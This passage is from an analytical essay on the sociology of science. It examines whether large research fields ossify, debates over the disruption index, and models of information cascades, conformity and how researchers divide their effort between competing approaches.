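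His other evidence is that people warned about bad statistics long before anything changed. One reader found a warning from the late 1950s that fields relying on significance tests weren't publishing their negative results. Ordinary researchers may not have understood such warnings, or may have understood them but had no reason to act. Another reader remembered a researcher who admitted, before the failed replications became a scandal, that most work in the field had shaky foundations, but who thought this was normal. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood et al., 2025) describes how publishing has become entangled with the competition for prestigious papers and citations. If this competition is the main problem, a field could publish bad statistics even if its researchers understood statistics very well.

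### Does the middle of the field decide?

The argument resembles the median voter theorem, in which the voter in the middle decides an election under certain conditions. The theorem works because every vote counts the same, but influence in research is much more unequal. *On the Neglect of Scientists with Low Research Productivity* cites Price, who showed that a tiny proportion of scientists produces a large fraction of all research and an even larger fraction of the most important research.

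Suppose a fifth of a field's researchers have four fifths of the influence. If they all reject p-hacking and everyone else accepts it, 80% of researchers accept p-hacking, but those who reject it have 80% of the influence. Laboratory heads would be in the influential fifth, since they set the standards for their staff. The most influential researchers may not be the most competent, though, because a researcher who p-hacks will usually publish more than one who doesn't, and may become head of a laboratory as a result.

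This is difficult to settle from existing studies because sociologists have concentrated on the most productive scientists, as the same letter on low productivity suggests. They know much less about what most scientists read, believe and repeat.

Ordinary researchers can also follow better ones if they can see whose work is better. One reader gave the example of engineering, where a mediocre engineer will copy whoever builds the most impressive machines. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane flies without understanding aerodynamics. In a field where people must know how to do good research to recognise it, the median researcher is a much bigger obstacle. On this account, the main problem in fields with poor replication records is that their results are hard to judge.

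A reader who worked in biomedicine said that researchers there spend years building tools until a result is so obvious that the statistics hardly matter. Someone else replied that results have to be that obvious only to convince the median researcher, and that sharper people had seen where the evidence was heading long before. Both can be right, since obvious results eventually get good ideas accepted, but the field may lose years waiting for them.

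The most damaging objection to Wentworth's conclusion is that a small community has a median member too. If ordinary members decide which ideas spread, they do so in a community of fifty as well as in a field of fifty thousand. A small community will do better if its ordinary members are better, but that advantage comes from whom it admits, and its size helps only by making strict admission easier.

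Without strict admission, the quality of a small community depends heavily on chance. If one researcher in five understands statistics well, a random group of five has a 6% chance of a majority who do, and a 33% chance of containing nobody who does. The website gwern.net has a 'small groups' directory of close-knit groups that had surprisingly large effects, such as the Bloomsbury Group of English writers and artists. The list is encouraging, but it leaves out the groups that achieved nothing, as do the histories of successful fields.

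Several readers doubted that LessWrong is strict about whom it admits. Academic researchers need years of training, while a new member of the forum only needs to write some posts, and can share a theory without running an experiment first. One reader worried more about communities that could never have a replication crisis because they make no claims anyone could try to replicate, and thought LessWrong sometimes came close to being one.

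Small communities are better at keeping rare ideas alive. Suppose 5% of 200 people would have the right idea about some problem. If they work as one large field, about ten of them have it, far short of a quarter of the field. If they work as 100 separate pairs, about ten pairs include someone who has it, and some of those pairs will probably adopt it. The other ninety pairs will be wrong in various ways, and an outsider would have to work out which pairs to believe. That is easy if the right idea makes an aeroplane fly, but very hard if only a good statistician can tell which idea is right.

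## How attention settles on the same few papers as a field grows

An idea that survives in one part of a large field does little for the rest unless people notice it, and researchers have more and more to read. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. Even if a field had stayed the same size over that period, its researchers would probably have had about twice as many papers to keep up with.

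Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that in large fields the canon, the most-cited works that everyone is expected to know, stops changing. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, using Web of Science, a database that sorts papers into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it publishes in a year, not the number of people in it.

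### Why the canon might stop changing

One of their two explanations is that readers are overloaded. Someone in a field with twenty new papers a year can judge each on its merits, but with twenty thousand, readers and reviewers have to use shortcuts, such as asking which famous paper a new one resembles. A paper that doesn't resemble any of them is harder to publish and less likely to find readers. Authors therefore tie their work to well-known papers, which serve as "intellectual badges", and avoid ideas they can't connect to one. A researcher with a new theory of how seabirds navigate might present it as a small correction to the best-known paper on magnetism, giving that paper another citation.

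The other explanation is that new ideas hinder one another. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, the small slides interfere and each grain affects only its surroundings. A promising paper usually spreads slowly, as people find it in other papers' reference lists. When thousands of papers appear at once, readers may move on before any of them has spread far.

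From these two mechanisms Chu and Evans derived six predictions about years in which a field publishes many papers:

1. New citations go more to the most-cited papers.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year.
3. A new paper is less likely ever to join that list.
4. The papers that do join it don't get there by gradually building up citations.
5. A smaller proportion of new papers disrupt existing ideas, and more of them develop those ideas.
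6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

All six held. But both mechanisms lead to the same predictions, so the results can't show which of the two is at work.

### What happened to the citations

Chu and Evans tested the second prediction by comparing the order of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their order in the next. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000.

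Citations also became more concentrated. These are the shares in electrical and electronic engineering as it grew.

| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Share to the top 1% | Share to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Slightly above 20% |

The top 1% nearly doubled its share, though five citations in six still went to other papers.

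In the largest fields, papers in the top 1% by citations received about as many citations each year as the year before. Annual citations fell by about 17% a year for papers just below them, and by closer to a quarter for those from the fifth percentile down. At those rates, a paper cited 100 times this year would be cited 100 times five years from now if it were in the top group, 39 times if it were just outside it, and 24 times if it were further down.

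New papers rarely reached the top of a large field, and those that did got there quickly. For successful papers from 1980, a fitted line gives a predicted median of nine years to reach the top 0.1% of a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field that publishes 100,000. Few fields, if any, could have been that large in 1980, so the second figure is probably an extrapolation. Spreading through reference lists is too slow to make a paper famous within a year, so such a paper probably needs a well-known author or an obviously useful result. This would give an advantage to people who already have an audience.

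### Is size the cause?

Large fields are usually older too. Researchers in a young field may try various approaches until they find a productive canon, which then attracts more people. The settled canon would then cause the growth. Bettencourt and Kaiser similarly suggested that shared methods let a field grow. Chu and Evans doubt that a field's first canon could remain the best guide for many decades, but accept that they can't directly rule out this explanation.

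*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* partly separates the effect of a field's size from that of its age by controlling for subject and calendar year. With those controls, a tenfold increase in papers added about 0.09 to the year-to-year correlation of the top 50, as much as about 15 years of ageing.

The headline correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.74 over two tenfold increases in papers per year, or about 0.25 for each, but the controls remove nearly two thirds of this apparent effect. If a field with a correlation of 0.25 grew from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000, the controlled estimate of its new correlation would be about 0.43. The rest of the difference comes from the passage of time and from other differences between subjects.

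As electrical engineering grew, researchers who had entered the field when it was small also shifted their citations toward famous papers. Chu and Evans compared the same authors' citations at different times. When the field was ten times larger, an author's citation was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% and about 2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. The field's size when an author entered it made very little difference. Generational change, in which newcomers who rely on famous papers replace veterans who read widely, therefore doesn't fully explain the fixed canon.

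This test is limited because a single field has only one size in any year. Chu and Evans controlled for a steady trend over time, but a less steady change, such as the arrival of online search, could be mistaken for an effect of size.

### Steadier rankings by arithmetic alone

The top 50 may also change less in large fields because chance affects the ranking less when papers get more citations, even if nobody changes how they choose what to cite. Suppose two papers average 20 and 25 citations a year, with the actual numbers varying by chance. The less popular paper will come out ahead in about 21% of years. If the field grows and the averages become 200 and 250, it will come out ahead in only about 1% of years.

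The same reasoning works for a whole list. Suppose the underlying popularity of the top 50 papers never changes, and has a standard deviation equal to 20% of its average, m citations a year. Popularity then contributes (0.2m)² to the variance in yearly citations, and chance contributes about m. The expected correlation between one year's citations and the next is

(0.2m)² / [(0.2m)² + m] = 0.04m / (0.04m + 1)

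The correlation is 0.29 with an average of 10 citations a year, 0.80 with 100, and 0.98 with 1,000. A tenfold increase in citations could therefore produce a rise as large as the one from 0.25 to 0.74. The 20% is made up, and these are correlations between counts, not ranks, so the match is not an estimate. A field that publishes more papers in a given year also produces more citations, so controlling for subject and year doesn't remove the problem, and some of the 0.09 may also be arithmetic.

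The problem also affects the finding that top papers in large fields keep their citations. In a small field, more of the papers in the top 1% got there through a lucky year and fall back the next.

It doesn't explain why the same authors cite the canon more, or why the top 1% takes a larger share. Chance should make citations look more unequal in a small field, because when most papers get only one or two citations, a few lucky ones can get far ahead. *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations* (Kim, Adolph and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to show that common measures of inequality fall when the numbers of papers and citations rise, even if nothing else changes. This bias would hide growing concentration, so the increase in electrical engineering is more convincing than the steadier rankings. The paper also found that most apparent differences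 in inequality between fields were artefacts, which is a reason to trust comparisons within one field more than comparisons between several.

Someone could test the arithmetic explanation by randomly deleting citations from large fields until their top papers had as many citations as the top papers in small fields, then recalculating the correlations. This would require the underlying Web of Science records, because Chu and Evans's public data contain only summary figures for each subject and year.

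### The disruption index

The last two predictions depend on a disputed measure. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to measure whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, give the usual formula:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

For a paper on seabirds' sense of smell, for example, i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. If i is 30, j is 10 and k is 60, the index is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10 + 60), or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1, and a paper with an index above zero counts as disruptive. The idea is that if later authors cite the smell paper without its references, it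 has made the older work unnecessary.

In Chu and Evans's data, 49% of papers were disruptive in this sense when a field published 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The share ranked among the most disruptive 5% of all papers was 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.6% at those same sizes. These figures come from lines fitted across fields and years, without the controls that Chu and Evans applied to the rankings, so anything that has lowered the index over time could look like an effect of field size.

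The index has fallen over time. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their critics think most or all of this decline comes from missing references in old records or longer reference lists in new papers.

### Missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that papers with only a few recorded references also tend to get inflated scores.

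On 12 August 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argue that missing reference data explain most of the decline in disruptiveness. According to The Economist, they say the 2023 study included about 970,000 papers with a score of 1, most of which had no recorded references. When they looked up a hundred such papers, 93 did have references. These errors were more common in older records, which made old papers look more disruptive than they were. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels, that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected. The comment's title is more cautious, claiming only that such artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

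Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they removed every paper without references from the critics' preferred database and still found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In their own data, after they adjusted for papers without references, the average score fell by 0.082, close to the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel winner's paper (0.131).

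Park and colleagues also say that a fifth of the critics' sample isn't research. It includes millions of editorials and obituaries, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides, and such items rarely have references. Of the hundred papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the criticism still held. Funk said they had done the reconstruction improperly.

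Park and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about missing references, because a decline remains after they remove the disputed papers. The dispute also matters less for Chu and Evans, who got their scores from Lingfei Wu. According to *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025), which Wu co-wrote, his group's earlier studies left out papers with no references. But papers missing only some of their references could still have scored too high.

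### Longer reference lists

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a longer reference list can lower a paper's index even when the paper has just as much effect on later research. In an earlier paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), Petersen and colleagues found that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A longer list is more likely to include a very famous work. If the smell paper also cited a textbook that 300 other papers cite, k would rise from 60 to 360, and the index would fall from 0.2 to 0.05.

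Petersen and colleagues also simulated the growth of a citation network in which no paper was more innovative than any other. As reference lists grew longer, the average index fell about as much as in the 2023 study. When the researchers stopped the lists from growing, the index began to rise. They then compared two kinds of *PNAS* article that differed mainly in length. The longer articles had 39% more references and index scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores.

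Chu and Evans's main figure avoids part of this problem, because it depends only on whether the index is above zero, and k can't change that. But longer reference lists can also raise j. Suppose anyone who cites the smell paper has a 3% chance of also citing any particular paper in its list. If the list has 9 references, about 24% of those who cite the paper will also cite at least one of them, so i is much larger than j and the paper counts as disruptive. If it has 23, about 50% will, so i and j are about equal and the index is close to zero. Across millions of papers, longer lists could move a large proportion from above zero to below it.

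Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by shuffling citations at random while keeping the number of references in each paper the same. A version of the index that leaves out k fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. But in a shuffled network, few papers cite both a given paper and one of its references, so this version stays near its maximum of 1 however long the reference lists get. The flat result therefore doesn't rule out longer lists as a cause of the fall in the real data.

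Percentiles can also exaggerate the decline. Petersen and colleagues point out that most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in the index can move a paper past many others. They studied 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after controlling for the length of reference lists, the index rose very slightly from 2005. This doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues, whose data start in 1945, since most of the fall could have come earlier.

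INSEAD, Park's business school, says more than 100 independent studies have documented a decline. Many of them use the same index or a close relative, so they could share its faults. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature that Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, even lists a 2024 paper by Holst and colleagues as evidence of a decline, because the year effects in its regressions were negative and significant. A better argument for a decline is that some studies found one using the text of papers or patents instead of citations. Others found rising disruptiveness in AI and fetal surgery, which we wouldn't expect from a purely mechanical bias.

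The AI result doesn't fit easily with Chu and Evans's argument, though, because AI isn't a small field. If it is becoming more disruptive as it grows, a field's age or its rate of new discoveries may matter more than how many papers it publishes. Of all their results, the fall from 49% to 13% gives the least evidence about the effect of size.

### Inequality among scientists

Citations have also become more concentrated among a small group of scientists. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, analysed 26 million papers by 4 million authors. The most-cited 1% of scientists received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.65 to 0.70 over the same period.

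This is evidence about change over time, and growth is only one possible cause. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the researchers suggests that very large teams and the merging of research fields may have contributed, but says more research is needed to establish this. The elite is also quite large. One per cent of 4 million is 40,000 people, or about 340 for each of the 118 disciplines that the study covered, according to University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. A few hundred people can disagree about a great deal, and they far outnumber the founders of any field.

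As a remedy, Chu and Evans suggest a clearer hierarchy of journals, in which the most prestigious ones give space to papers that depend less on the canon. This would concentrate attention further, but on newer work, and might help a good new idea become known across a field. It would also give a few editors more power over what everyone reads, and their biases would be less likely to cancel out than those of a hundred independent gatekeepers.

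### Do people who cite the same papers agree?

According to Chu and Evans, the most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. It describes a way of measuring small amounts of protein with a dye. Two biologists who disagree about nearly everything can both use the dye and cite the paper, so its years in first place show only that the method is useful. Chu and Evans say it would be hard to call the field stagnant.

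The most-cited paper in all of science, from 1951, describes another protein test. Physics Today's editorial *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether methods papers could explain Chu and Evans's results in general, but rejects this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* aren't about methods. One of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But physicists who cite that paper needn't agree about what to study next.

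If overloaded readers are the cause, citations should be an especially poor guide to opinion in large fields, because authors may cite a famous paper only to tell readers what kind of work theirs is. The electrical engineers who cited the canon more as their field grew may have changed how they presented their work without changing their views.

Evidence about the concepts researchers use comes closer to showing what they think. According to the inventory, Kedrick and colleagues (2024) studied 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016 and found that turnover in a field's core concepts fell by about 16%. Researchers who share concepts probably ask similar questions, but they can still give different answers. For example, two people who both write about a magnetic sense may disagree over whether seabirds have one.

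A fixed canon doesn't have to come from a field's founders. The protein paper appeared more than thirty years after Delbrück, Luria and Hershey began the phage group, and none of them wrote it. If a field's size does fix its canon, it fixes whichever papers are most cited when the field becomes large, so a founder's paper would have to remain among the most cited until then. Finding out how often that happens would require tracing who wrote the top papers in many fields, and when, which these citation studies haven't done.

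## What makes researchers in a large field copy one another, and what keeps them apart

Researchers in a large field may come to share a view simply because they copy one another, which would explain their agreement where a fixed canon doesn't. They sometimes have good reasons to copy. If everyone who studies seabird navigation is building magnetic coils, a newcomer may reasonably suppose that they know something he doesn't.

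### Following the people ahead

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how copying others can go wrong even when everyone reasons well. In an information cascade, people who act one after another stop using their own information because the choices made before theirs seem to outweigh it.

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to work on magnetism or smell, and smell is the right choice. Before deciding, each runs a test that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. A researcher who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own test.

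The first researcher's test wrongly points to magnetism, so she chooses magnetism. The second researcher's test also points to magnetism, and he chooses it too. The third can work out from their choices that both tests favoured magnetism. Even if her own test favours smell, it is outnumbered two to one, so she chooses magnetism. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, because she would have made it whatever her test showed. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

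If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chance that the field ends up in the wrong cascade is therefore

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09 / 0.58

or about 16%. On average, a cascade starts after three or four people have chosen, and nobody who comes later adds anything. A field of 10,000 is as likely to be wrong as a field of 20. If everyone had published their test results and gone with the majority, even a field of 101 would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

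Cascades produce agreement within a field without making separate fields alike, because the first few people to choose decide the outcome, however many follow them. In this example, the chance that ten separate fields would all settle on smell is less than a fifth.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reviews laboratory experiments on cascades and reports that groups mostly behave as the theory predicts, though individuals don't. Some people trust their own information more than they should, which helps those who choose after them by revealing what that information was. But people also fail to notice that choices made late in a cascade carry almost no information, which makes the cascade worse.

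*Information Cascades and Social Learning* points out that cascades are also fragile. If just one later researcher published a test favouring smell, the net evidence for magnetism would fall from two tests to one, and the next researcher would again have reason to rely on his own test. Researchers regularly publish data, so cascades about facts should often break. Cascades about what to work on probably last longer, because people rarely publish their reasons for choosing a topic.

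### When everyone sees the same results

Publishing everything has a drawback if researchers test only the approach they currently favour. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between work on an old treatment and work on a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it.

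The new treatment really is better, but by chance both trials go slightly against it, each with a result that would be 1.5 times as likely if it were worse. Once all four researchers have seen both results, their probabilities that it is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and more work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

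Zollman simulated small groups of people who chose between two treatments and saw the results of some or all of their colleagues. In a ring, each person saw only two neighbours' results. A wheel was a ring in which one person was also connected to everybody. In a fully connected group, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster. When Zollman tried every possible network of three to six people, the networks with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable.

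A group seems to risk settling on the wrong answer when an unlucky result reaches everyone at once, whoever obtained it. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who devised the model, found that an infinitely long line of people who see only their neighbours' results is certain to reach the right answer. If a "royal family" whose results everyone sees joins the line, the whole population can get it wrong. This looks like a warning about founders, but in Zollman's simulations the fully connected group, which has no central person, did worse than the wheel, which has one.

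How much this matters depends on the size of the group and the difficulty of the question. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model under a much wider range of conditions. Zollman had compared treatments that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points if the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage grew when researchers ran fewer trials per round and shrank in larger groups.

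With 100 members and the nearly identical treatments, the fully connected group still found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, and the ring found it in 100%. The fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the fully connected group would need less than two years and the ring about 165.

Large groups do well because they collect more data and because someone is nearly always testing the better treatment. If each researcher is equally likely to start out for or against it, there is about a 3% chance that nobody in a group of five will try it at first. In a group of 100, the chance is less than 1 in 10^30. So the model gives one good reason to trust a large field's shared view more than a small one's, at least if the large field's members get their evidence independently. A founding group of five with noisy evidence and a choice between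 approaches that look about equally good is close to the worst case.

Hiding results makes little sense when a group already has too little data. Rosenstock and colleagues instead suggest that some people keep testing the less promising option, or that the group agree in advance on how much evidence it needs before giving an option up. They also caution that the models are too simplified for anyone to know which real communities they describe.

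### Wanting to fit in

Researchers sometimes know which option is better and still don't choose it. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands. About 10% of their patients had been dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% at the midwives' clinic next door. The death rate fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, suggest that a wish to act like their peers may have influenced these doctors. They admit the doctors may also have found Semmelweis's theory of disease too implausible to believe, or thought him a quack.

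One model of conformity is like Zollman's, except that people care about matching their contacts as well as about success. Each person scores an option by its expected success, plus k for every contact who chose it in the last round and minus k for every contact who chose the other. Suppose a doctor believes that hand washing works 55% of the time and not washing works 50% of the time, and none of her five contacts washed in the last round. If k is 0.0005, washing scores 0.5475 and not washing scores 0.5025, so she washes. If k is 0.1, washing scores 0.05 and not washing scores 1, so she doesn't.

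In simulated groups of ten, everyone chose the better of two options in 96% of runs when k was 0.0005, but in only 55% when it was 0.1. Groups did worse with more options. With k at 0.5, they found the best of three options 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time. Groups that gave conformity no weight found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

More data would end a cascade, but it helps much less when people already know which option is better and don't want to stand out. A larger difference between the options helps more, because the benefit of the better one can then outweigh the discomfort of being different. Conformity should therefore do the most damage in fields where researchers lose little by using a slightly worse method.

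Conformity can also divide a field. When Weatherall and O'Connor joined two close-knit simulated groups by a single link, the groups settled on different options in 25% to 50% of runs if the pressure to conform was strong enough. The person at the link often knew from the other group's results that its option was better, but kept doing what her own group did.

A central person did not help either. With k at 0.1, the better option won 87% of the time in a ring but only 57% in a wheel, because the person at the centre influenced everyone and was under pressure from everyone. Real leaders can be under less pressure. In 1722 Princess Caroline, wife of the future George II, had her daughters deliberately infected with mild smallpox to make them immune. English doctors had resisted the practice, but it then spread quickly among the nobility. Like the stubborn founder in the earlier averaging example,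 she could influence others without caring much what they thought. Such a person can start a bad habit in a community as well as end one.

### Copying whatever looks successful

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested whether copying successful work is safer than copying popular work. They ran 2,301 simulations of communities of 20 to 200 scientists. The simulated world had three to eight variables, which followed regular patterns in some regions and were only noise everywhere else. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network fitted to the results of that scientist's experiments.

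Over 300 rounds, the scientists exchanged data and copied parts of one another's theories. Those whose theories fitted the data poorly were more likely to copy. Their preference for the theories that looked best, which Louis and Dubova call success bias, was stronger in some runs than in others. The scientists could see only how well a theory fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also see how well it predicted the simulated world.

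The theories fitted the collected data better than they predicted the world, even when the scientists learned nothing from each other. This gap grew as the world became more complex and was larger in communities with a strong success bias. Theories fitted to noise looked excellent, so scientists copied them.

Success bias also made theories more alike. The typical distance between the predictions of two members of the same community was 5.45 in the quarter of runs with the strongest success bias and 20.74 in the quarter with the weakest. Strong success bias improved the worst theories, made the best ones worse, and hardly changed the average theory. The median error for the worst quarter of theories was 114 with strong success bias and 168 without it. For the best quarter, it was 88 with strong success bias, even in communities that were good at recognising quality, and 68 without it.

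Copying is very useful to a field when the main risk is that somebody will use a terrible method, because it improves the worst work. But it also limits the best work, so it may not be worthwhile when everything depends on one person having an excellent idea.

Louis and Dubova then used a search procedure to adjust the scientists' habits so that their theories would look as successful as possible. The search led to strong success bias and complicated theories. The resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success, so a random set of habits would usually have worked better.

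Influence in these communities was about as unequal as citations are in several real fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for citations. This is weak evidence that scientists chase apparent success, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons, such as older papers having had more time to collect them.

We can't tell from the simulations whether growth makes success-biased copying better or worse. Every community ran 2,500 experiments in total, so 200 scientists had no more data than 20 did. In a real field, more people would usually collect more data, which should make it easier to tell good theories from lucky ones. All the scientists in a given run also had the same habits, while a real field has at least a few people who ignore fashion.

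### Crowding without copying

Researchers can crowd into one area without copying one another. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) assumes that scientists all have the same information and that each picks the project with the highest expected value. A follow-up to successful work usually has a higher expected value than a new line of research, so they all work on follow-ups.

Suppose ten researchers work one after another, and each can add a project worth 1 to an established line. The first project in a new line is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3, averaging 0. If it succeeds, every follow-up is worth 3, and if it fails, everyone can go back to the established line. If all ten stay with the established line, they produce 10 in total. If the first researcher opens a new line, the expected total is 9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 18. The field would gain 8 on average, but the first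 researcher would expect to lose 1, so nobody opens one.

In Mandler's model, scientists who don't know what others are doing may start new lines of research because they have no established one to follow. He was thinking partly of particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the field had abandoned quantum field theory for the "bootstrap model". A group of physicists in the Soviet Union, isolated from this trend, kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model. However, this is only one case, and one in which the isolated group's work succeeded.

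Researchers do seem to be drawn to large topics. *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) found that the number of new papers on a topic grows roughly as k^α, where k is the number of papers the topic already has. An α of 0 would mean that size makes no difference, and an α of 1 would mean that topics attract new papers in proportion to their size, as camps attract newcomers in the Pólya urn.

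| Discipline | α in top journals | α in other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Biomedical science | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Every figure is between 0 and 1, so larger topics attract more new papers but grow more slowly for their size. With α at 0.73, a topic ten times as large as another attracts only about 5.4 times as many new papers. If a physics topic with 700 papers and another with 70 kept growing at those rates, the larger would have about 16,000 papers by the time the smaller had 7,000. Its lead would have shrunk from ten to one to about 2.3 to one, whereas an early lead in the urn lasts.

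Li and colleagues can't tell whether researchers choose large topics because they are large or because the best questions are there. They also used established lists of topics, so they could easily miss a new topic that doesn't have a code yet.

### Rewards for going elsewhere

Competition may be what pulls researchers away from crowded topics. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how scientists divide themselves between approaches when the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. According to Zollman, they concluded that the existing way of assigning credit serves science best.

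Suppose there is a 60% chance that seabirds navigate by magnetism, a 30% chance they navigate by smell, and a 10% chance they use neither. If n people work on the right approach, the chance that one of them solves the problem is n/(n + 20). The solver gets all the credit, and everyone working on that approach is equally likely to be the solver.

In a field of five, everyone should choose magnetism. Each then has a 2.4% chance of the credit, compared with 1.4% for someone who is the only one working on smell. In a field of 100 where everyone works on magnetism, each person's chance is only 0.5%, and the first to switch to smell would have nearly three times that chance. People will therefore move to smell until the two approaches offer about the same chance of credit.

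| How 100 researchers divide | On magnetism | On smell | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier approach | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone competes for credit | 73 | 27 | 64% |
| Best division for the field | 62 | 38 | 65% |

In this example, researchers who compete selfishly achieve nearly all the possible improvement. Growth also makes the field diverse. In a field of up to 22 people, everyone does best by working on magnetism, but in a larger one, some do better by working on smell. A small founding group may all pursue one approach because it is the best bet for each of them, without any founder imposing it.

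The numbers are made up, and the example assumes that researchers know the odds and can switch approaches freely, which someone with ten years of experience building magnetic coils can't do. Competition also leaves slightly too few people working on smell. This agrees with a general point in Zollman's survey that individuals left to themselves may explore too little, because everyone benefits from exploration but the explorer bears the burden.

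Researchers don't always gain credit by leaving a popular approach, either. A researcher who works on an unpopular one has fewer colleagues to cite her and fewer reviewers who understand her work. In Mandler's model, rewarding scientists for citations sometimes leads them to open too few new lines of research and sometimes too many.

### Agreement inside a specialty

Growing fields also split. If Price was right, a field of 10,000 would consist of about a hundred groups. But in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that only about three to six schools of thought can hold a whole field's attention at once, which he called the "law of small numbers". Thinkers become known by arguing against rivals, so there is rarely just one school. Attention is also limited, so when there are too many schools, some fail to attract enough followers to survive.

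Price and Collins could both be right, because a hundred groups can exist without everyone in the field having heard of them. If a field can have at most six well-known schools, leading one becomes much harder as the field grows. Six leaders are 1 in 5 people in a field of 30, but 1 in 500 in a field of 3,000. But Collins drew his law from the history of philosophy, where experiments rarely eliminate a school, so it may not hold in a laboratory science.

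A field that has split into specialties can look uniform within each one and varied as a whole. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has five specialties of 200, each with its own preferred approach. In each specialty, 90% of members favour that approach, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining four. Two random members of the same specialty agree 81% of the time, but two random members of the whole field agree only 20% of the time, the same rate as if everyone had picked an approach at random.

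A simple change to the averaging model explains how such divisions can last. In what Zollman calls the bounded confidence model, people ignore opinions too far from their own. Suppose three people put the probability that seabirds navigate by magnetism at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three others put it at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each person averages their own opinion with all the others within 0.35 of it. After one round, the first three are at 0.2 and the others at 0.8, and they stay there. If they had all listened to everyone equally, they would have agreed on 0.5.

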